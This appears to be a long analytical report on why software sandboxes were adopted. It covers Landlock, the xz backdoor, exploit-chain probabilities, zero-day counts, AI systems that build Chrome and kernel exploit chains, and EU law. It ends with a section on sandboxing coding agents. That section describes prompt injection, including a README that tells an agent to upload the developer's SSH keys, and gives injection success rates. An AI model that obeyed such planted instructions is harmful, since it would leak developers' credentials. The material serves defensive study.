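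Obenour (2023) thought the maintainers should decide which system calls to allow and accept some breakage. They could list the calls that are reasonable after startup, when the program has loaded its plug-ins and settings. Obenour would consider a plug-in "broken" and in need of fixing if it opened files or network connections after that. To limit the disruption, forbidden calls could return an error instead of killing the program.

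Solar Designer, by then working on security for the Rocky Linux distribution, doubted that packagers could work out the exact system calls each program needs. He thought this was too much to expect of someone who maintains many packages. The list could also change when another package was updated, so the packager would have to tie the program to particular library versions and rebuild it whenever they changed. He suggested that broad promises like OpenBSD's might be more realistic.

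Salaün (2023) replied that Landlock avoids this problem because its rules aren't tied to system calls. He thought policies from packagers would help sandboxing spread but couldn't be as precise as policies built into the program itself.

The developer of a file converter knows when it has opened both files and needs no others, but a packager who restricts it from outside has to allow every file that any user might want to convert. A good seccomp policy requires the developer's knowledge of the program and the packager's knowledge of the libraries, and usually nobody has both. Landlock makes knowledge of the libraries largely unnecessary, so it has a better chance of spreading beyond a few specialists.

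### Landlock now, and the xz backdoor

Landlock has gained users since the 2023 search. Its *Integrations* page lists about 55 projects, including Arch Linux's package manager, the network monitor Suricata and the GNOME service that extracts information from users' files. Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu and most other large distributions enable Landlock in their kernels. The list overstates Landlock's use in ordinary programs, because many entries are libraries or sandboxing tools, and six were proposals that the projects hadn't yet accepted. The list also includes several tools for confining AI agents, though OpenAI's Codex now uses Landlock only as a fallback, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026).

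One of the listed programs, the widely used compression tool xz, added Landlock in version 5.6.0 in February 2024. The same version contained a backdoor that let whoever held a secret key run commands as root. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer and had become a co-maintainer. The malicious code was in xz's library, which the SSH server on some Linux distributions loads indirectly. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in late March after noticing that SSH logins took half a second longer than usual.

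Jia Tan had also disabled the new sandbox in one of xz's two build systems. Before building xz, that build system compiles a short test program to check whether the computer supports Landlock. If the test program fails to compile, xz is built without the sandbox. Jia Tan added a stray period to the test program so that it could never compile. The original maintainer, Lasse Collin, removed the period the day after the backdoor became public.

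A working Landlock sandbox wouldn't have stopped the backdoor, because it would have confined only the xz command, and the malicious code ran inside the SSH server. Most distributions also built xz with the other build system, which still enabled the sandbox. Jia Tan's purpose is unknown, but removing the sandbox would have made a later attack through the xz command easier.

The trick was hard to notice because the build still succeeded and xz worked normally. The usual advice for Landlock has a similar weakness, since a program that can't get a sandbox is supposed to run without one. That is reasonable for users with old kernels, but a distribution that knows its kernel supports Landlock could make the build stop when the check fails.

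The xz case also weakens the argument for leaving policies entirely to a program's developers, since anyone who gains control of the source code can remove the program's sandbox. A policy applied from outside the program would remain. Landlock allows both kinds of policy, because each new set of rules can only add restrictions. Salaün gives the example of an image viewer under three sets of rules. The first, from the login session, allows most of what users do. The second, from a sandboxing tool, allows access to the viewer's settings and the picture folder. The third, from the viewer itself, allows access only to its cache and the chosen picture. If an attacker disabled the third, the first two would still apply.

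Salaün has since written a tool for adding such outer layers. It applies a stored policy to unmodified programs, depending on the folder in which the user is working (Salaün, 2026, *Island*). Program authors, distributions and users could supply and combine policies. When he presented the tool in January 2026, he called it "pretty young" and warned that it couldn't fully isolate programs on most desktops, because programs could still contact local services outside the sandbox. Version 9 of Landlock's interface has since added a way to block many of those connections.

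## What sandboxes changed for attackers

Most programs still have no sandbox, but attackers have had more than 15 years to adapt to the ones in browsers, document readers and phone apps.

In a 2010 blog post, Jeremiah Grossman, founder of the web security company WhiteHat Security, wrote that an attacker typically needed only one flaw to take control of a whole machine. With a sandbox, the attacker needed at least two, because they had to exploit the program and then escape the sandbox. He thought the second flaw would be much harder to exploit, and that a sandbox had much less code to get right than the program inside it. His examples were Chrome, its Flash plug-in and Adobe Reader.

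### The arithmetic of two exploits

Grossman's argument can be written as a formula:

P(compromise) = P(entry) × P(escape given entry)

To compromise a sandboxed program, an attacker must take over the sandboxed process (entry) and then get the rights that the sandbox withholds (escape). The chance of compromise is the chance of entry multiplied by the chance of escape after entry. Without a sandbox, entry already gives the attacker those rights, so the second factor is 1. Suppose a month's work gives an attacker a 50% chance of entry and, after that, a 10% chance of escape. The attacker succeeds 50% of the time without the sandbox and 5% of the time with it, so in this example the sandbox cuts the risk to a tenth.

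The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on the second factor being and staying small. It is small only for an attacker who doesn't yet have a sandbox escape. Many sandboxes rely on the same kernel, and an exploit for that kernel may work from several of them until the bug is fixed. Suppose an entry exploit takes one month to write for each program, and a kernel exploit takes four. Attacking one sandboxed program then takes five months instead of one. But if the same kernel exploit works from every sandbox, attacking ten programs takes 14 months instead of 10, an increase of only 40%.

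Readers of Grossman's post raised similar objections. One wrote that people had relied on kernels for decades to keep ordinary processes apart, but that no kernel was strong enough to do it. The same reader asked why a more complex mechanism would do better. Another pointed out that the two flaws needn't be in the same program. Code inside Internet Explorer's sandbox could insert itself into Adobe Reader's sandboxed process, so an attacker could get in through a flaw in the browser and escape through one in Reader.

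The second factor also grows if flaws become easier to find. Suppose new tools let the attacker make ten attempts in a month instead of one, each still with a 50% chance of entry and a 10% chance of escape. The chance of at least one entry is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, and the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

| | Entry | Escape given entry | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | 50% | 100% | 50% |
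| Sandbox | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Sandbox, but the attacker already has a kernel exploit that works | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| No sandbox, ten times as many attempts | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Sandbox, ten times as many attempts | 99.9% | 65% | 65% |

With the new tools, the sandbox reduces the risk by about a third, compared with nine tenths before.

The formula doesn't cover attacks that work without escaping the sandbox. Grossman acknowledged that sandboxing did little against attacks that stay within the browser, such as those that use one website to attack another.

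### Zero-days in 2025

Google's threat researchers count the zero-days that attackers are known to have used each year. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 for 2025.

| Where the flaw was | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Products for companies, such as firewalls | 36 | 43 |
| Operating systems, including those of phones | 31 | 39 |
| Everything else, including browsers | 11 | 8 |
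| Total | 78 | 90 |

So at most eight of the 90 were in browsers. In 2021, about half of the zero-day exploits found in real attacks targeted browsers, according to a survey of ten years of browser bugs by Lim and colleagues (2021). That survey used a different list, so the two shares aren't strictly comparable, but Charrier and colleagues also report a marked decrease since 2021 and 2022.

Part of this decrease may come from how the flaws are counted. An attack that needs only a browser flaw adds one zero-day to the list, but an attack that also needs a graphics driver flaw and a kernel flaw adds three. If attackers went from the first kind to the second, the browser share would fall from 100% to 33% with no change in the number of attacks. Charrier and colleagues say that chains of three or more flaws inflated the 2025 count for phones.

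Two real attacks on Chrome for Android each combined three flaws: one in the renderer, one in the graphics software, and one in the kernel or a kernel driver. That is one more than Grossman's two, because the graphics process stands between the renderer and the kernel. These two cases don't show what share of browser attacks needed a chain.

On Samsung phones, attackers needed only one flaw to get access to all the photos and videos in the phone's shared media collection. They sent malicious images, apparently through WhatsApp, and exploited a memory error in a Samsung system service that scans the user's pictures for AI features. The service decoded the images in its own process without a sandbox, and the decoder was written in C++, so the service broke Chromium's Rule of 2. Charrier and colleagues haven't confirmed that this flaw was a zero-day, but two zero-days from 2025, including the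 Apple image flaw of August, could be exploited under the same conditions.

The Samsung and Chrome attacks suggest that sandboxes force attackers to collect more flaws. But these are only examples of attacks that somebody caught, and attacks that chain more flaws together may be easier to catch because they give investigators more to find.

### What the prices show

Escapes should cost more than entries if they are harder to find. In early 2025, Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered up to $55,000 for a working exploit that took over a sandboxed process such as the renderer, and up to $250,000 for an escape. The escape reward was for an attack starting from an already compromised renderer, and a researcher who supplied both parts could get both rewards. By this measure, the sandbox raised the price of an attack from $55,000 to $305,000, about five and a half times as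 much.

But a company can change its bounties even when the difficulty hasn't changed. In 2026 Google responded to a surge of reports from people using AI tools by cutting its basic reward for a memory error in Chrome to $500, with more for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, some rewards fell to a tenth of their previous size, while a full chain still earned up to $250,000. The reward for an escape rose sharply relative to other rewards because Google was receiving more reports of ordinary flaws, not because escapes had become harder.

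Brokers, who buy exploits to resell them, also advertise prices. These prices are no better as a measure of difficulty, because brokers pay for secrecy and reliability too, and an advertised price doesn't prove that anyone sold at it.

High prices also don't stop every buyer. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* reports that Google could attribute 42 of the zero-days to particular kinds of attacker, and that it definitely or probably linked 18 of those to commercial surveillance vendors. These companies sell spyware to governments and can spread the cost of an exploit chain over many customers. A criminal who wants to infect ordinary home computers has much less reason to pay for one.

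### Where attackers went instead

If sandboxes only moved attackers to other targets, the total number of attacks might not fall. The yearly count of zero-days has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, even as attackers changed targets.

Plug-ins were an early alternative, and some attackers probably moved to Java when Adobe Reader became harder to exploit. Attackers lost this option as browsers dropped plug-ins.

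Other attackers targeted the operating system. Lim and colleagues observed in 2021 that attackers often escaped the browser's sandbox through system services, drivers or the kernel instead of through the broker. The browser escapes from 2025 that Charrier and colleagues examined all exploited something specific to the operating system or the graphics hardware, rather than a general flaw in the browser's sandbox, though one also relied on Chrome's failure to check a special value that Windows uses. This pattern makes sense, because a driver or kernel flaw may be useful against more than one program.

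Network appliances, such as firewalls and the gateways employees use to connect from home, are now among the main targets. Security and networking products accounted for 21 of the 90 zero-days. Many involved basic mistakes, such as failing to check input or a user's permissions. The real number is probably higher, because most appliances at the edge of a network can't run the monitoring software that companies use on their computers.

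Some appliances have a second barrier. In late 2025 Google's researchers obtained an exploit for a SonicWall remote-access gateway. The gateway's management website ran under an account with limited rights, so the attackers needed another flaw to become root. They had a zero-day in a local service that ran files without checking for a valid signature. This attack also needed a chain of flaws, but the last step looks much simpler than escaping Chrome's sandbox.

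Browser sandboxes do not explain all of this shift. A compromised appliance at the edge of a company's network gives a spy access to the network behind it, so these appliances would be attractive even if browsers were easy to exploit. Attackers also differ in what they target. Just over half of the zero-days attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security products, while surveillance vendors kept working on phones and browsers.

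Attackers can also get around a sandbox by deceiving the user, for example into clicking Office's "Enable Editing" button, but there is little sign that deception has replaced exploits. In the break-ins that Google's Mandiant division investigates, exploited flaws are the most common way in, ahead of phishing and stolen passwords. Attackers also combine deception with exploits. NSFOCUS's *Top Security Incidents of 2025* (2026) describes Operation ForumTroll, which began with carefully targeted phishing emails and then used a zero-day to escape Chrome's sandbox on Windows.

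### Sandboxes, updates and other defenses

Browsers became safer even though their known flaws increased. Lim and colleagues found that reported security bugs rose sharply in all the major browsers after 2010, as browsers gained features and researchers got better tools for finding bugs. Chrome's 2008 evaluation had predicted that, with a sandbox, many such bugs would not be enough on their own for an attacker. Several other defenses also arrived over the same period, so sandboxing may not explain all of the improvement.

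Faster updates made it less worthwhile to attack flaws that browser makers had already fixed, and shortened the time a zero-day kept working after someone detected it. Memory defenses changed which flaws attackers used. In 2014 most exploited bugs were in the code that tracks a page's structure, and they typically involved using an object after the browser had deleted it. Browser makers began storing different types of object separately and delaying the reuse of memory. By 2017 attackers were using more bugs in JavaScript engines. Both kinds of code ran inside the sandbox, so sandboxing can't explain this change.

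By 2020, Mozilla had also replaced about 12% of Firefox's components with Rust code. Memory errors in the browser's media parsers dropped noticeably.

Charrier and colleagues take the low number of browser zero-days as a sign that browser hardening works, but they add that attackers have become better at hiding. Some of the fall may therefore be because defenders detect fewer of the zero-days that attackers use.

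Sandboxes and software updates strengthen each other, so it is hard to divide the credit between them. Suppose each flaw an attacker holds has an independent 10% chance of being fixed in a given month. An attack that needs one flaw has a 90% chance of still working at the end of the month. If a sandbox forces the attacker to chain three flaws, that chance falls to 73% (0.9³), because fixing any one of them breaks the chain. Updates also make the sandbox harder to defeat, since the attacker has to replace any flaw that is fixed.

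Sandboxes are the most direct explanation for the extra flaws in each chain, but the number of attacks they prevented is unknown. Lim and colleagues were less optimistic than Google about the overall contest between attackers and vendors. They thought attackers were still well ahead and that vendors had mostly added defenses long after each wave of attacks.

### AI systems that find and chain flaws

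All of this evidence comes from a time when writing an exploit chain took skilled people months. That changed quickly in 2026. Early in the year, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit a set of Firefox flaws. After several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, it had exploited two of them. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Schneier reports in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, turned Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks. Anthropic gave only about 50 organizations access to that model.

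In August the security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build a chain of three flaws that got from a web page to the computer outside Chrome. It crossed two sandboxes, the one inside the JavaScript engine and the one around the renderer. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, gives three figures for the time such a chain takes:

| | Time for a full Chrome chain |
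|---|---|
| A team of four, before language models | 6–9 months |
| XBOW's first chain | 2 months |
| XBOW's chain of August 2026 | 6 days |

The six days followed months of practice. The AI agents searched the source code, tested ideas and drafted the exploit, while the researchers chose targets, challenged the results and decided which parts to combine. The AI charges came to about $40,000, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Google paid its top reward of $250,000, so the price of an exploit chain is now an even less reliable guide to what it costs to make.

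Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks on widely used software that an unreleased model built after initial prompting, with little human involvement. One combined four flaws to escape Chrome's sandbox on a Mac. Another let a malicious website read a Safari user's data from other sites, such as their email. That access can be as valuable to an attacker as a sandbox escape.

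Searching the kernel for flaws has also become cheaper. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single run of its AI system in 2026 confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let a local program gain higher privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, which Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts at roughly $1,280 per flaw. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion.

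These results raise both factors in the formula, but the second had more room to rise. Escapes used to be scarce because few people could find them and fit them to an entry exploit, and AI systems can now do much of that work. The sandbox's design still matters, because the less code a confined process can reach, the less there is for an AI system to search. A flaw that an ordinary program can exploit may be out of reach for a renderer whose filter blocks the necessary system calls, so many of the 948 probably can't be used as browser escapes.

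Defenders can run the same search on their own software, and once they fix a flaw, no attacker can use it. Anthropic reported 62 serious Chrome flaws that Google had fixed by October, including 13 sandbox escapes, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026). OpenAI's system wrote a patch for each of its 948 kernel flaws. Arghire (2026) reported in *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* that one round of Chrome and Firefox updates in September fixed more than 100 flaws, including some sandbox escapes.

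XBOW's chain is a small example of how this hurts attackers. Google already knew about one of the flaws in an early version of the chain, which nearly ended the attempt, but XBOW had a spare flaw ready and used that instead. An attacker who knows of many flaws can lose a few and still carry on, so defenders have to remove most of them.

In the earlier example, ten times as many attempts raised the chance of escape from 10% to 65%. If defenders removed nine tenths of the escapes, each attempt might have a 1% chance instead of 10%. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds would then be just under 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), about the same as the attacker's chance before the new tools.

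That calculation assumes that users have the fixes. Chrome downloads updates automatically, but they take effect only when the user restarts the browser. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September 2026 and that its developers use AI models to find and fix flaws. It also warns against judging security by the number of published flaws, because software makers don't have to assign public identifiers to flaws they find themselves. Owners of phones and network appliances often wait longer for fixes, and on a device that no longer gets updates, every newly published escape keeps working.

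## Incidents or foresight: comparing the cases

AI systems have cut the time needed to build an exploit chain from months to days, so a program now faces more attacks if its sandbox takes years to arrive. That time varied widely across the nine sandboxes below. The attacks listed for each sandbox are known attacks on the same product from before its maker committed to the sandbox.

| Sandbox | Designed | First shipped | On by default | No longer optional | Earlier attacks | Who bore the cost |
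|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH's privilege separation | March 2002 | May 2002 | June 2002 | 2017 | CRC32 flaw, 2001 | Administrators, OpenSSH's developers |
| Internet Explorer 7 | By June 2005 | November 2006 | November 2006 | Never | Drive-by downloads | Microsoft, add-on makers |
| Chrome | By 2008 | September 2008 | September 2008 | Still optional | None on Chrome, many on rivals | Google |
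| Adobe Reader | By July 2010 | November 2010 | November 2010 | Still optional | Five zero-days | Adobe |
| iPhone apps | 2007 | Probably 2008 | Probably 2008 | Probably 2008 | None known, but viruses on other phones | App developers |
| Mac App Store | 2007 | 2011 | June 2012, new apps | June 2012, new apps | None known on store apps | App developers, users who lost features |
| Site Isolation | From 2013 | By January 2018 | Mid-2018 | Still optional | None known | Google, users (memory) |
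| BlastDoor | Unknown | September 2020 | September 2020 | September 2020 | Unclear | Apple |
| OpenBSD's pledge | 2015 | March 2016 | March 2016 | March 2016 | None known | OpenBSD's developers |

Both kinds of Apple app are assigned the design date of Seatbelt, their underlying mechanism. The OpenSSH dates are the most exact. OpenSSH's *release 3.2.2* (2002) included privilege separation as an experimental feature on 16 May, and *release 3.3* (2002) turned it on by default 36 days later.

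### Three explanations

If attacks drove adoption, attackers should already have hit the product in a way that the sandbox would contain, and the vendor should have added the sandbox because of those attacks. Internet Explorer and Reader meet both conditions. OpenSSH meets only the first, because Provos gave undiscovered bugs as his reason and didn't mention the CRC32 attacks.

The number of sandboxes that count as reactions to attacks depends heavily on the definition. Under the strict definition, which requires that the vendor built the sandbox because of an attack on its own product, two of the nine qualify. If an earlier attack on the product is enough, whatever the vendor's reasons, OpenSSH is a third. If attacks on similar products also count, Chrome and the iPhone bring the total to five. Much of the disagreement over whether sandboxing was reactive is about whether learning from attacks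 on a competitor's product counts as foresight.

The case for foresight also needs two premises: that designers expected undiscovered flaws, and that this expectation was enough to get a sandbox shipped. Chrome and pledge fit both well, and OpenSSH mostly does. Google also started on Site Isolation because it expected such flaws. But the second premise fails for much of the history. Goldberg and colleagues had a sandbox for document viewers in 1996, 14 years before Adobe did. Mozilla's developers described the danger of a single-process browser in 2013 and still took years to act on it. Foresight alone therefore can't explain when a vendor acted.

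A compromise is that foresight supplied the mechanisms and attacks determined when vendors switched them on. That explanation fits almost any case if any earlier idea counts as a mechanism. For example, Unix had chroot before OpenSSH needed it, and Windows had restricted tokens before Reader needed them. A fairer test is to look for a vendor that shipped a sandbox, left it off, and turned it on after an attack.

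Only three of the nine have a gap between those dates. Site Isolation fits best, although researchers discovered Spectre and no known attack had used it. OpenSSH fits partly, since a private report of a flaw may have hurried a change that the developers had already planned. With the Mac App Store, the pressure was for delay. Apple postponed its deadline twice, and no attack brought it forward.

The table suggests that it also mattered how much existing software the sandbox would break. Chrome and the phones had no old add-ons or apps to support. OpenBSD's developers could change their programs along with the kernel. OpenSSH was an established program, but separating it meant changing only about 2% of its existing code. A sandbox could break far more for users of Internet Explorer and Reader, and the makers of both acted after attacks. Site Isolation doesn't fit this pattern well, because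 Google spent years rebuilding a successful browser before any known attack made it necessary. Still, attacks seem to matter most when a sandbox would be hard to add to something people already use.

### The worms that didn't lead to sandboxes

Serious attacks do not reliably lead to sandboxing, and can lead to quite different defenses. Between 2001 and 2004, the worms Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser spread through flaws in Windows network services and database servers without anyone having to open a file, but they did not lead to sandboxing.

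Microsoft mostly responded in other ways. It moved to a monthly schedule for security updates in October 2003, and in August 2004 it released Windows XP Service Pack 2, which turned on the firewall by default. It reduced the rights of some services, including the processes that handled web requests in Windows Server 2003, but it didn't sandbox Windows services generally.

This was a reasonable choice. Microsoft had released a fix for each of the four flaws between 17 days (Sasser) and six months (Slammer) before the worm appeared, so faster updating would have protected most victims. A firewall blocked strangers from reaching any of the services, without requiring changes to the services themselves.

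A sandbox might not have stopped the worms from spreading. Slammer fit in a 376-byte packet, ran in the database server's memory and sent out copies of itself. It didn't need to read a file or gain administrator rights. A sandbox that let the server use the network would have let Slammer use it too, much as OpenSSH's sandboxed child process can still open network connections.

The firewalls did contribute to sandboxing later, because attackers turned to browsers instead and Microsoft then built Protected Mode.

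### Hindsight and missing cases

Popular programs are attacked so often that it is easy to find an attack that came before a sandbox. Reader had seven known zero-days in 2009 and 2010, or 3.5 a year. If they had come at random times, a random date would have had an 83% chance (1 − e^(−1.75)) of falling within six months after one. So the timing of Adobe's announcement is, by itself, weak evidence that attacks prompted the sandbox. Arkin's statement that the sandbox was meant to stop the kind of attack Reader had suffered is much better evidence.

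A more serious problem is that the table includes only products that got a sandbox. Diffusion researchers call a similar problem in their field pro-innovation bias. They study how new ideas and products spread, but they have mostly studied the ones that succeeded, partly because failures leave fewer traces.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 10,000 programs and attackers hit 100 of them. Vendors sandbox 10% of the attacked programs and 0.5% of the rest:

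| | Programs | Sandboxed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 10 |
| Not attacked | 9,900 | About 50 |

In this example, an attack makes a program 20 times as likely to be sandboxed. Yet someone who looked only at the sandboxed programs would find that five out of six had never been attacked, and might conclude that foresight explained nearly all sandboxing.

A proper comparison would include attacked products that stayed unsandboxed, such as many network appliances, and the thousands of Linux packages with neither a known attack nor a sandbox. It would also include sandboxes that failed to catch on, such as Java's Security Manager. Nobody has a list of attacked and unattacked programs that records which were sandboxed, so the sandboxing rate in each group is unknown.

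The nine cases aren't independent either, because a few well-informed people and companies account for many of them. Three come from Apple, and two are parts of Chrome. Provos designed OpenSSH's privilege separation and then worked on the drive-by studies that Chrome's designers cited.

### Protection that nobody notices

In *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002), the sociologist Everett Rogers writes that people are slow to adopt ideas that require action now to avoid something unwanted later, partly because the reward is delayed. His subject was addiction, but the argument covers other precautions. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) includes burglar alarms and flood insurance among the precautions that are hard to get people to take.

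When a sandbox prevents a break-in, its owner usually never finds out. This was true for administrators who ran OpenSSH in 2002. They could turn on privilege separation from 16 May, but Miller knew of only a couple of people who had tested it.

The drawbacks were easy to see. Mascord (2002), in *OpenSSH 3.3 released [be careful of not having sshd user or /var/empty]*, warned that the server wouldn't restart after the upgrade unless a special user account and an empty folder existed, so an administrator logged in remotely could lose access to the machine. Mascord had luckily turned on Telnet, an older, unencrypted way to log in, before trying the upgrade. According to the security warning that Openwall (2002) passed on to users of its Owl system, compression was disabled on some systems and PAM, a set of login modules, was causing "major headaches".

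De Raadt's announcement that month gave people a reason to accept these drawbacks immediately. Diffusion researchers call such an event a cue to action because it gets people to do something they already thought was a good idea. Two days later the flaw was public, and administrators could see what the precaution had done for them, which most precautions never show so clearly.

Rogers's theory explains the administrators' behavior better than that of the developers, who built the whole design within weeks although no attack had shown a need for it. The theory also matters less once a vendor turns a sandbox on by default, because users then get the protection without deciding anything, though somebody still has to persuade the vendor.

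### Costs that fall on someone else

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that insecurity is at least as much a problem of incentives as of technology. He expected trouble wherever the people able to protect a system weren't the ones who would suffer if it failed. His example was cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

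Adobe was in a similar position with Reader. Only Adobe could divide the program, but users lost their data when an attack succeeded. Users also had little way to judge how safe Reader was. Anderson illustrates what this does to a market with an older example from economics, in which buyers can't tell 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each from 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, so they offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Although Reader was free, Adobe had a similarly weak incentive to improve its security, because a company gains little from security that its users can't judge.

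The zero-days changed this by causing problems for Adobe itself. It had to rush out one update after another, and security experts were publicly telling people to switch off parts of its program. This suggests that attacks sometimes lead to a sandbox because the vendor starts to bear some of the harm. Adobe publicly said the sandbox was meant to stop attackers, though, so the role of harm to the company is an inference. Google may have needed less pressure from attacks, because it made its money from people using the web, and its own search results led some of them to malicious pages.

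Some of the harm falls on people who never used the product. *Information Security Economics* describes a proposal from 2000 to treat insecure computers like air pollution, with tradable credits for vulnerabilities. Anderson mentions a related argument that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from hijacking it, along with thousands of others, to overload Amazon's or Microsoft's website. The owners of worm-infected computers had the same weak incentive to prevent harm to others.

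Protection can also help people who don't have it. *Information Security Economics* cites a study of LoJack, a hidden tracking device for stolen cars. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, car theft fell sharply, because thieves couldn't tell which cars were safe to steal. Reader's sandbox probably did less for people without it. An attacker can often find out which version someone is running, or send a malicious file to many people and compromise those who still use Reader 9.

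Anderson also predicted that makers of operating systems would avoid mandatory security. Users choose systems that have many programs, so makers have to please developers, and strict rules make developers' work harder. Some developers left Apple's Mac store when they had to adopt the sandbox, which supports the prediction. Phones are a counterexample, because Apple and Google imposed limits while they still needed developers, and the developers came anyway.

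### Borrowing a sandbox

Vendors can avoid much of the development work by using an existing sandbox. Provos and colleagues noted that other programs could use the basic functions of OpenSSH's monitor, and thought this would improve security because more people would inspect the shared code. In *Privman*, Kilpatrick (2003) presented a library for splitting Unix programs this way, and complained that existing approaches to secure programming were "neither achieving acceptance nor having sufficient impact". Privman didn't become common either. A library can provide the messages between two processes, but the developer still has to decide what belongs in each.

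Chrome's code spread much further. Microsoft rebuilt its Edge browser on Chromium in 2020 and got the sandbox with it, as did Opera and Brave. Mozilla used Chrome's sandbox code in Firefox on Windows, and Adobe used parts of it in Reader. None of them had to work out for themselves how to start a Windows process with almost no rights. Mozilla and Adobe still had the harder task of dividing their own programs.

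Electron shows that a product can include a sandbox without using it. Developers use Electron to build desktop applications such as Slack and Visual Studio Code. It combines Chromium with Node.js, which lets JavaScript open files and start programs. Many Electron apps gave their pages direct access to Node.js, which doesn't work inside Chromium's sandbox. Electron therefore left the sandbox off by default until version 20, in 2022, and an app's developer can still turn it off.

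Developers also copy the rules themselves. Alhindi and Hallett found similar seccomp filters in the small programs ansilove, bdf2sf and logswan. Flatpak, which runs Linux desktop apps in sandboxes, copied its list of forbidden system calls from another tool, whose list was influenced by a third project. Alhindi and Hallett saw no errors in these copies but found the habit worrying. Copying a list of forbidden calls is riskier than copying a list of allowed ones, because when Linux gains a dangerous new call, every copy permits it until somebody updates that copy.

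A program can also inherit a sandbox from a dependency that handles the untrusted data. For example, an image viewer that uses the glycin library decodes images in a separate, confined process.

This kind of spread is hard to classify as driven by incidents or by foresight, because a developer who switches to glycin because it is the standard GNOME library may not have thought about attacks.

### What the law adds

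The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) gives vendors a reason to act before anyone attacks their product. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to other devices or networks. None of its essential requirements mentions process sandboxes, because lawmakers wanted rules that didn't depend on a particular technology. Three of the requirements come close, however. Where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes them applicable, products must:

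- come with a secure default configuration;
- limit their attack surface, meaning the parts an attacker can reach;
- reduce the impact of an incident with "appropriate exploitation mitigation mechanisms".

A sandbox is an obvious way to meet the last of these, but a manufacturer could argue that memory protections or a safer programming language are enough. The rule on defaults may have a more direct effect. In 2013 Adobe had a stricter sandbox that blocked a real attack, but most users didn't have it turned on. Under this law, a company that left such a sandbox off by default would have to explain why that default was secure.

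The law applies in stages:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining requirements, including those on product design |

Fines for breaking the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In Anderson's terms, the law moves some of the cost of insecurity back to the people who can prevent it.

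The EU's Cyber Resilience Act leaves out much of the software that lacks a sandbox today. Free software is exempt if its makers don't earn money from it, and this exemption probably applies to a large share of Linux packages. Foundations and companies that support free software for commercial use have lighter duties and can't be fined. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 have to meet the design requirements only if their makers substantially modify them after that date. But a company that builds a free image decoder into a product it sells is still responsible for the product, so some pressure may reach volunteers' code through the companies that use it.

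Enforcement is another weak point. Manufacturers of ordinary products can assess themselves. Browsers, operating systems and container software face stricter procedures, which can involve an outside body chosen by the manufacturer. Anderson criticized a similar arrangement in 2001, when vendors paid for their own security evaluations and could look for the most lenient evaluator. The European Union tries to limit this by requiring assessment bodies to tell each other which certificates they have refused.

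Unlike the design requirements, the reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market. Manufacturers report to public authorities, so outsiders may see only part of the information. If the authorities publish enough of it, researchers could finally count the attacked products that never got a sandbox.

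## How coding agents are sandboxed, and who uses the sandbox

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the agent in the code editor Cursor. They normally run under the developer's account, so without a sandbox they have the same ambient authority that makes a hijacked image viewer dangerous.

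### Why an agent is untrusted even though its user started it

A coding agent writes its own commands, and they may run without anyone reading them first. Wang and Zheng (2026) note in *Sandlock* that a single task can involve installing packages, running tests and trying out new scripts dozens of times a minute.

The agent also reads text written by strangers. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an AI system will read it, to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a project's README might contain an instruction to upload the developer's SSH keys as part of the setup. Attackers usually needed a flaw in a browser or document reader to run their own code, but a coding agent runs commands as part of its job, so an attacker only has to get it to follow the injected instructions.

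Training makes agents harder to manipulate, but some attacks still succeed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that prompt injections in one benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. Agents also make mistakes without any attacker, and a command that deletes the home folder does the same damage whether an attacker planted it or the model misunderstood the task. *SideKernel* therefore treats the agent itself as the adversary, whatever the reason for its behavior.

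### Why people stop reading approval prompts

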